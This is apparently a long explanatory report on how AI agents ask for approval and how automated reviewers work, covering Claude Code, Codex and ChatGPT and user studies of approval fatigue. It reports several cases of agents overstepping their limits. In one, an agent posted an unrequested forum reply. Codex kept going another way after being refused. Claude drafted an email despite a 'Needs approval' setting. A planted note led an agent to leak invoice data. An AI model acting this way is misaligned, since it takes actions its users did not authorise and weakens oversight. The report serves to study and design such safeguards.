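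*PegasusAI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with rules of this kind. Scientists use its coding agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. By default, an agent can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project without asking, but it must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory. It always needs approval to submit a computation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. The restriction on writing outside the project also protects the permissions themselves, since an agent that could edit its own configuration might loosen them.

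### Three tests for an action

The first consideration is whether anyone can undo the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action that depends on what the tool does and how difficult a rollback is in practice. A person's approval does not make an action easier to reverse.

OpenAI's Codex applies this test to folders. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends letting the agent edit a folder if version control tracks it and giving it read-only access otherwise. Version control keeps earlier copies, so the agent's edits can be undone. Codex also makes the version-control records read-only by default, so that the agent cannot damage what is needed to undo its edits.

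A second test is how much harm the action could do. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents handle risk, rates the harm of a message by its content, so a scheduling error is minor and leaked credentials are serious. A rule based only on the tool's name cannot distinguish these messages, because the agent would send both with the same tool.

AURA-Eval also rates the scale of an action, but counts only what the action itself touches. The Meta agent's reply would score low because it added one post to one thread. The exposure came from what an employee did after reading the reply. An operator deciding whether an agent may give advice alone has to consider what readers might do with it, which is much harder to write into a rule.

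The third test is who will see the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) recommends more scrutiny for actions that affect other people or external systems than for local ones. A private answer reaches one person, who asked for it and knows what the agent was told to do, while a reply in a thread reaches people who didn't ask for it and don't know the agent's instructions. However, a larger audience inside a company also includes more people who could spot a mistake, so audience size is a better guide to the risk of leaking information than to the risk of bad advice.

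Roitman adds the agent's confidence that it has understood the request, the cost of the action, and whether the agent has done anything similar before. Confidence would matter for a vague request such as "can you look at this?", but the model usually judges its own confidence, and it may be quite confident even when it has misread the request.

### Where a forum reply belongs

Published schemes disagree about whether an agent may send messages without approval. Roitman classes sending an email, deleting files and making purchases as irreversible actions that always warrant approval. If the agent only saves an email to the user's drafts folder, Roitman's scheme notifies the user without stopping the agent. OpenClaw's newer template lets an agent send any message or post that the user asked for. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a middle level of autonomy at which an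 action needs human approval, a way to reverse it, or a way to limit its effects. A forum reply with a delete button could be allowed at that level without approval.

There is a good case for allowing such replies. The author or a moderator can delete or correct a post within seconds, and nobody outside the company sees it. Other people in the forum can also correct a wrong answer. If every reply had to wait for an engineer, a question asked in the evening might go unanswered until morning. The operator could instead let the agent post and have someone check the reply afterwards, which Zhou and colleagues list as a common alternative to approval in advance.

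Deleting a post removes only its text. AURA-Eval distinguishes between restoring data and reversing real-world consequences, and the consequences of a reply that contains instructions may not be reversible. Once the employee at Meta had acted, deleting the post would not have closed access to the data. Restoring the old permissions would have stopped further access, but anyone who had already read a record would still have known what it said. A check after posting would have helped only if it came before the employee acted. Deletion could also make things worse, because someone who had already followed the advice might never see a correction.

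A forum reply is therefore reversible until somebody relies on it, and how soon that happens depends on what the reply contains. An agent's summary of a document can probably stay up for a day without causing trouble. But somebody may act within minutes on instructions for changing a live system, particularly if they asked for them and are waiting. The second argument is stronger for such replies, and an operator who can identify them has good reason to require approval for them, even if other replies go straight to the forum.

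### Alternatives to asking

Besides approval, several other controls on posts restrict what the agent can do, so they depend less on someone reading an approval prompt carefully.

The principle of *least privilege* is to grant only the access a task requires. An operator following it would leave out the posting tool when the agent only has to analyze a question. Coding agents already offer something similar. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent researches a problem and proposes changes without editing the source code, and Codex has a read-only mode. Without the posting tool, the engineer at Meta would have had the small inconvenience of copying the answer into the thread by hand if it seemed worth sharing. The agent would also have been unable to ask the colleague a follow-up question, which could matter if the original question left out an important detail.

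Read-only access protects the user only while it is in force. When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, one option immediately lets the agent act without routine prompts. This saves time for a programmer who wants the changes made, but it also means the agent can take actions that weren't in the plan the user read.

Someone also has to work out which privileges each task requires. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems, one of which uses mathematical optimization to find the smallest set of privileges a task needs. Developers often take simpler measures or none. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), nine of 35 developers had restricted the data and tools their agents could access.

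A draft-only tool gives the agent slightly more freedom. It can write a reply and save it where the engineer will find it, but only the engineer can publish it. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who asks a tool to draft an email explaining a fee change to a client, then edits and sends it. However, the agent cannot finish anything while its user is away, and unsent drafts can pile up. When a person publishes a draft under their own name, readers may also lose the label that identifies the text as a bot's work.

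If the agent has its own account, the forum itself can enforce the limit. An administrator can let the agent read widely but post only in a test thread, and the logs show which posts came from the agent. Thareja and colleagues instead run their agents under the user's identity, so every computation has a responsible person attached and an agent never has a privilege that its user lacks.

The risk of giving an agent its user's identity is that it can post wherever the user can. If the agent instead uses a shared account, it may read a confidential thread and reveal the contents to an employee who has no access. Some developers in *The Perils of Agency* matched the agent's data access to the user's to prevent this. The safest approach is to permit only what both the user and the agent's own account may do, but this means more accounts to manage and more refusals that employees find hard to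 understand.

Permissions can also expire with the task. Claude Code can open a network address for a single approved command and close it afterwards. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets such as passwords available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. A forum could issue permission for one reply in one thread within the next hour. This would keep an old "always allow" click from authorizing a post months later, but it would not stop a bad post within the hour. A long task may also outlast its permission and stop halfway.

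Finally, the harness can delay publication. Roitman suggests giving the user about 30 seconds to cancel a medium-risk action. That is too short for an engineer who has switched to other work. Ten minutes would often be enough, and would be only a small inconvenience to the colleague unless the question was urgent. The reply still goes out if nobody looks at it, so a delay suits posts that are usually wanted and rarely dangerous.

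For the task at Meta, read-only access or a draft-only tool seems better than an approval gate. According to published accounts, the engineer had asked only for an analysis. Either restriction would have prevented the unapproved post without relying on anyone to pay attention. An approval gate makes more sense for an agent whose regular job includes answering forum questions.

### What current products allow by default

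Few users change a product's default settings, so the defaults apply in most cases. In 2026, three widely used products from Anthropic and OpenAI handled actions that were neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden quite differently.

| Product and date | Runs without asking a person | Asks a person | Probable treatment of a forum reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Reading, edits in the working folder, and other actions that a second AI model accepts | When a rule requires it, or after repeated blocks | The second model decides, unless a rule requires approval |
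| Codex, June 2026 | Reading, edits and commands in the working folder, without network access | For edits elsewhere, network access and some connector actions | May require approval, depending on the tool's label |
| ChatGPT's chat mode, May–June 2026 | Actions outside its permission policy | For every action the policy covers | Approval each time, if the policy covers posting |

Claude Code has moved furthest from asking people for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions start ordinary terminal sessions in auto mode, where a *classifier*, a second AI model, reviews actions in place of the user. Claude Code first applies the operator's rules, then allows most reading and most edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.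 Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

The classifier is supposed to block anything that goes beyond the user's request, so it might well stop a reply when the user had asked only for an analysis. It also blocks messages containing sensitive details that the user has not authorized for that recipient, and comments that would trigger an automated deployment. The published list of blocked actions does not include giving incorrect technical advice, so a classifier could work as Anthropic intends and still allow a wrong answer that the user had asked the agent to publish.

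Users can also tell the agent in conversation not to do something, and the classifier will treat that as a reason to block it. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the block can be lost if compaction removes the instruction, much as happened to Summer Yue. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee. Claude Code enforces these rules itself rather than relying on the model to follow them, according to a separate Anthropic page. An organization can also require approval for particular connector tools, which would suit a tool that posts to a company forum.

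In Codex, the user reviews approval requests by default but can hand eligible ones to a reviewing agent. Whether Codex would request approval before posting a forum reply depends on how the connector's developer labeled the posting tool. Codex always requests approval before using a tool labeled destructive. For a tool labeled as having side effects but not as destructive, OpenAI says only that Codex can request approval. The Mattermost connector's posting tool is labeled as writing data but not as destructive, so OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Codex would request approval before using it.

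ChatGPT's permissions depended on which mode the user ran it in. Michael and Roesner found that chat mode asked for approval for every action its policy covered, and they found no way to turn the prompts off or approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they could not set any permissions for the browser. An employee might therefore have had to approve each forum post ChatGPT sent through a connector, but been unable to require approval for posts it typed into a web page.

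Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents and saw a tendency toward two extremes: frequent prompts, which give users control but take a lot of effort, or AI reviewers, which take little effort but are hard to inspect. None of the research proposals they surveyed fully combined low effort for users, formally defined rules and enforcement that always gives the same result.

### When a gate is worth the reviewer's time

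A gate on posts saves more time than it takes if

p × r × L > c

where *p* is the chance that a post is harmful, *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful post, *L* is the loss from a harmful post, and *c* is the time needed to review one post. The left side is the average loss that the gate prevents per post.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 0.5 percent of an agent's posts are harmful, that each harmful post loses the company 2,400 minutes of work (one person's 40-hour week), and that a review takes one minute. Without reviews, the average loss is 0.005 × 2,400 = 12 minutes per post.

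| Chance of catching a harmful post | Loss prevented per post | Review time per post | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6 minutes | 1 minute | Saves 2.6 minutes |
| 5% | 0.6 minutes | 1 minute | Loses 0.4 minutes |

The gate breaks even when the reviewer catches one in 12 harmful posts, or about 8.3 percent. Reviewing 1,000 posts would take 1,000 minutes and prevent 3,600 minutes of damage at a 30 percent catch rate, but only 600 at 5 percent.

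The catch rate is high for an unwanted post, which the engineer can recognize almost at once, and lower for wrong advice, which the engineer may be unable to judge.

A post can also be both unwanted and wrong, as the one at Meta was. An engineer who rejects a post because they never wanted one also keeps its bad advice off the forum, even without noticing that the advice is bad. Suppose that a quarter of harmful posts are also unwanted, and that reviewers stop 95 percent of those but only 5 percent of the rest. The overall catch rate would be 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 5% = 27.5 percent, and the gate would prevent 3.3 minutes of loss per post. If users had asked for every post, the catch rate would drop to 5 percent and the same gate would waste time.

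This suggests asking for approval when an agent tries to publish after its user asked it to analyze something, and relying on other checks when the user asked it to answer. A harness cannot reliably tell these requests apart when they are loosely worded, but it could offer separate "analyze" and "answer" buttons.

The result also depends on the size of the loss. If a serious incident occupied 20 people for two eight-hour days, it would take 19,200 minutes of staff time, and even a reviewer with a 5 percent catch rate would prevent an average loss of 4.8 minutes per post. Meta has not published how much staff time its SEV1 took, and exposing personal data causes harm that staff time doesn't measure. A company that fears rare but very large losses can reasonably keep a review step that seems wasteful in the basic example.

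An operator can prevent more loss per minute of review by reviewing only the riskier posts. Suppose that a tenth of posts recommend changes to live systems, and that 4 percent of these are harmful, compared with about 0.11 percent of the others. The overall rate of harmful posts is still 0.5 percent. A gate that caught only 5 percent of harmful posts would prevent, on average, 4.8 minutes of loss for each risky post and about 0.13 minutes for each of the others. Reviewing a risky post would save time overall even if it took four minutes, provided that the harness could identify such posts accurately and with little overhead.

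The formula leaves out the time colleagues spend waiting for approvals and the value of good answers that reviewers reject. If a reviewer wrongly rejected 2 percent of good posts, each of which would have saved the person who asked 20 minutes, the gate would lose another 0.4 minutes per post and the break-even catch rate would rise from 8.3 to about 11.7 percent. Reviewers may also become less careful as requests multiply, so requiring approval for harmless posts can lower the catch rate for dangerous ones.

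AI reviewers are attractive because they reduce *c*. If a review takes none of an employee's time, even a low catch rate can be worthwhile. That may explain why Claude Code now uses one by default. But a model reviewing another model's advice may accept the same wrong answer, and its false rejections still take up users' time.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, arguing that reviewing every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of them. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.5 percent of posts are harmful, a company would need about 600 independent posts without a single harmful one. Approval records would not be enough, since a reviewer who misses most bad advice would also record it as harmless. The company would have to find out what happened after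 people followed the advice. PegasusAI Studio asks users who rerun a failed computation whether the assistant's suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues had no responses to analyze when they wrote their paper, and apart from edits to the user's own project, they had not yet let agents take any class of state-changing action without confirmation.

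## Whether people catch bad actions when asked to approve them

A confirmation gate stops a bad action only if the person who sees the request rejects it. In everyday use, people reject very few requests. In experiments, they also approve many dangerous ones, though the number depends heavily on what the screen shows and how many requests they have already answered.

### How often people approve

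The most detailed usage data come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent.

These figures don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of an agent's requests if 97 percent were harmless. The better test is how people respond to the few harmful requests.

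Many users let agents take some actions without asking. In June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were so broad that they in effect allowed every command, for instance by allowing anything that runs through Python. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

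People let agents act without individual approvals more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes an earlier Anthropic analysis, in which new users did this in about 20 percent of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, that share passed 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. Watching can work when an agent drifts off course over several minutes, but it does little to prevent a forum post, which others can see as soon as the agent sends it.

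Skipped and unhelpful prompts also appear in reports of actual damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains.

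### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

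A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster. Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and decided not to read any of it.

However, about 77 percent of developers said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. A request to post a reply after the user had asked only for an analysis would be both a write request and unexpected. But these developers were volunteers describing their own habits, and people may overestimate how carefully they read.

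Rejecting a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. An engineer who rejects a forum post might mean "not in this thread", "not with this wording" or "don't publish anything", so an approval gate should let the engineer say which.

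### Approval fatigue in an experiment

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve requests without reading them when there are many. Anthropic ran the largest test of this, with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it.

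Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. In the earlier invented example weighing review time against losses, a gate broke even at a rejection rate of 8.3 percent, so it would have been justified only at the early rate.

The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain the whole result, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. Some may not have understood it, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. People working on their own code have more to lose. Testers who had answered more than 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start.

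Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automated reviewer, on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, and people caught only six that it missed. For this kind of command, requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6 percent.

### Asking less often

One remedy is to ask users fewer questions, for example by having them write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two alternatives. The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day, in which it took 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by buying an airport lounge pass or reading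 private messages.

One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI reviewer let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant. A third group first wrote four rules, covering spending, sending or publishing, deletion, and access to private information. For each rule, they chose whether to allow such actions, be asked first, or forbid them.

| | Asked every time | AI reviewer first | Own rules first |
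|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants who set rules in advance saw fewer prompts but were also less protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions until a prompt appeared. When asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two unwanted actions and no necessary ones, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

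It is unclear why the people who had written rules were so much more likely to approve. They saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, so they may already have been more open to those actions. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment, although the original sample gave a similar result. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the rule-writing group and the group asked to approve every action remained statistically significant, but the difference between the rule-writing group and the AI-reviewer group did not.

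The AI reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, who then approved 46 percent of them. Detecting a questionable action is therefore not enough to stop it if the software leaves the decision to someone who tends to say yes.

Approval wasn't necessarily a mistake, though. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't call for it, but a participant might still have welcomed it. Among those asked every time, 88 percent approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 35 percent let the assistant read their bank transactions.

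Other proposals try to reduce prompts by predicting what the user would want. Of the 21 permission systems Michael and Roesner surveyed, five predict permissions from context such as the user's request, and a sixth learns from a limited set of past decisions. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. Two others update their rules based on the user's approvals but offer no way to undo the changes.

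Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since the user may just be tired or facing a deadline. A system that learned from a user who clicks "allow" 97 percent of the time could turn inattention into a standing rule. The user would then see fewer prompts without having decided to trust the agent more.

### Asking at better moments

Approval prompts can also be better timed. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) began *When Should Users Check?* by watching eight people use commercial agents. Seven disliked checking only the finished result, because an early mistake could ruin everything after it. When participants found an error, they usually looked back through the steps for its source, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest.

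The researchers turned this pattern into a model that schedules checks to minimize the expected total time, given the chance that each step succeeds and the time needed to check the work, find an error and redo the later steps. For one task they assumed 16 steps and a success rate of 93 percent per step, so about 31 percent of runs would finish without an error (0.93¹⁶ ≈ 0.31). At that rate, some checks along the way are worthwhile, but checking after every step would waste time.

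In the main experiment, 48 participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Everyone did each type of task twice, once with checks at scheduled points and once with a single check at the end. Scheduled checks cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The reduction was about 29 percent when the agent's error came early and only 2 percent when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5 percent slower.

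Each check also took 38 percent less time on average, because participants had only the latest steps to examine. Shorter checks could help with fatigue, but Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, not whether people stopped harmful actions. Six of each participant's seven runs contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one. The agent could also repair every mistake by redoing steps. Redoing steps can't undo what someone has already done in response to a forum post, and a schedule designed to save time might place the check after the post.

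### Showing more on the screen

Another remedy is to give reviewers better evidence. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user wanted to withhold.

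The experiment had 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four approval screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
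| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed a quote of the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and one statement explaining how they were connected. In the invoice example, the participant read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The screen didn't label the action a violation, so the participant still had to compare it with the restriction.

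Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organizing the same facts around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by a further eight percentage points, but the researchers' 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about four, so this layout may be no better than a plain log of the same facts. Neither layout worked well when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

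Better evidence also takes longer to read. The last screen added about 17 seconds per decision compared with the short description, or 28 minutes over 100 requests, and participants rated it as considerably more demanding. If an agent asks 100 times a day, people will probably stop reading that screen too. The detailed screen makes more sense for a few consequential actions, which is another reason to cut routine prompts first.

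The screen needs a reliable source for what it displays. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and ignores the agent's account of them. Each new file inherits the history of everything the agent read to make it, so a summary of confidential rows stays marked as coming from them. The monitor classes a proposed action as allowed, as a violation, or as unknown if the record is incomplete. In a separate test, it detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, and a screen that relied on it couldn't warn people about the ones it missed. When the monitor could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5 percent.

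### Approving a whole plan

A user can approve a plan before the agent starts instead of approving each action. People seem to engage much more with plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests.

The difference is large, but it doesn't show that people catch dangerous actions more often when they approve plans. A user may reject a plan because it is inefficient, incomplete or not what they had in mind, and these reasons are probably far more common than safety concerns. Users also choose when to ask for a plan and may do so mainly for work they care about. None of the studies discussed here measured how often people notice a harmful step in a plan.

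Plans do have one advantage for catching overreach. A plan shows how the agent's intended actions fit the whole task, while a permission prompt often shows a single command without its purpose. If a plan listed the steps "read the thread", "draft an analysis" and "post a reply", an engineer who wanted only an analysis could easily spot the unwanted last step.

But the engineer would be approving the post before the agent had written it, so they couldn't judge its advice. If the harness posted the final answer automatically, the plan might not mention posting. A sensible approach is to ask the engineer to approve the plan at the start and ask again before anything leaves their private session.

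### Automated review

According to Anthropic, an AI model reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage checks the same evidence more carefully and can allow the action.

A check can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent, or about 40 actions. But the share of overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6 percent to 17 percent, a figure Anthropic calls "the honest number".

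That figure comes from only 52 actions from real sessions, where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. If they were a random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full review missed 5.7 percent. In the study with paid testers, auto mode missed 11 percent, but those commands were clearly dangerous, which probably makes them easier to recognize than an overeager attempt to help.

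Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety problems, to look for weaknesses. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of Apollo's artificial attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, so the improvement went beyond fixing known examples.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. People who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work, or the safety systems may flag different kinds of sessions in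 each mode.

Automated review can also operate without the user's knowledge. In the Claude chatbot, which is separate from Claude Code, Michael and Roesner set a permission to "Needs approval", but the software created an email draft without asking. Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool. Creating a draft is fairly harmless, but they had reason to expect a prompt, given the setting's name.

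### One fallible model checking another

The main objection to automated review is that it relies on one language model to check another. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, call this a circular dependency. If an attacker can mislead an agent with instructions hidden in a web page, the same trick may work on its reviewer. They also argue that some requests are ambiguous in ways no model can resolve, because only the user has the missing information.

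An April 2026 survey covered 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plug-ins. Fifteen of the 21 products asked for approval while the agent was running, and by the survey's classification none relied on a model to infer whether an action matched the user's intent. The survey interpreted this as evidence that companies had learned not to remove people from such decisions. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, which weakens that argument because a leading company now lets a model make most of those decisions.

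Anthropic addresses the circularity by showing the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the reviewer's decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the reviewer directly. In Anthropic's tests, showing the reviewer the omitted text made it worse at catching overeager actions.

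Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test 72 attack scenarios with hidden instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is encouraging, but most of the protection came from the models themselves rather than the reviewer. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average.

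Hiding the agent's text doesn't solve the problem of ambiguous requests. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the code's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a miss rate well above Anthropic's figure, especially because some file edits never reached the reviewer.

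The more persuasive reply is that human reviewers make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues themselves describe current approval systems as broken and say that users become "OK-button machines". An automated reviewer that misses a tenth or even a third of dangerous commands is a large improvement on a person who catches 13.6 percent of them. It has less of an advantage over someone who gets a few requests a day and reads each one, and Anthropic accepts that auto mode could be a step backward for such a person.

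In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This avoids relying on a tired person or a fallible model, but it also rules out some useful work.

### A prompt before a forum reply

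None of these studies tested a prompt such as "Post this reply to the forum?", and their results vary too much to give a single estimate of how often people would catch a bad post.

| Experiment | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, asked every time | 7 of 18 | 60% |
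| Hossain and colleagues, consequence screen | 6 of 12 | 76% |

People did worst when bad requests were rare, as they usually are at work. Someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands has less reason to keep looking than someone who meets a questionable action every second or third time. The studies also differed in their participants, the wording of their prompts and what they counted as bad, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from rarity.

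The closest match to the forum prompt in Yan's experiment is an unrequested public post that the assistant proposed, saying the user was traveling. Among people asked about every action, 7 of 34 (21 percent) approved it. The approval rate was 30 percent with the AI reviewer and 48 percent among people whose own rules triggered the prompt. People approved this post less often than any other overreaching action in the experiment.

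People might object less to a forum reply than to a post about travel plans, which obviously harms privacy and has little benefit. Answering a colleague's question looks helpful, so it may be closer to the call to the airport, which nearly everyone allowed.

The engineer would probably read the prompt more carefully if the agent asked only before publishing, rather than before every search and file read. Designers could also follow Hossain and colleagues by quoting the engineer's original request beside the proposed reply. An engineer who had typed "analyze this question" would then see that the request didn't mention posting a reply, without having to remember what they typed.

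Claude Code's automated reviewer should block a reply if the user asked only for an analysis, but a more loosely worded request would make that less certain. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. If the user asked "can you take this one?", the reviewer could easily make its most common mistake, which is to assume the user has consented when they haven't.

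Wrong advice is harder to catch with any of these remedies. The experiments covered actions that were dangerous or went beyond the task, not incorrect technical answers. An automated reviewer that can't see the results of the agent's research has little basis for judging an answer, and people often accept an AI's mistakes even when they have time to think. The consequence screen traces where a file came from, but the exposure at Meta depended on what a colleague would do after reading the post, which could not appear in a log of the agent's earlier steps.
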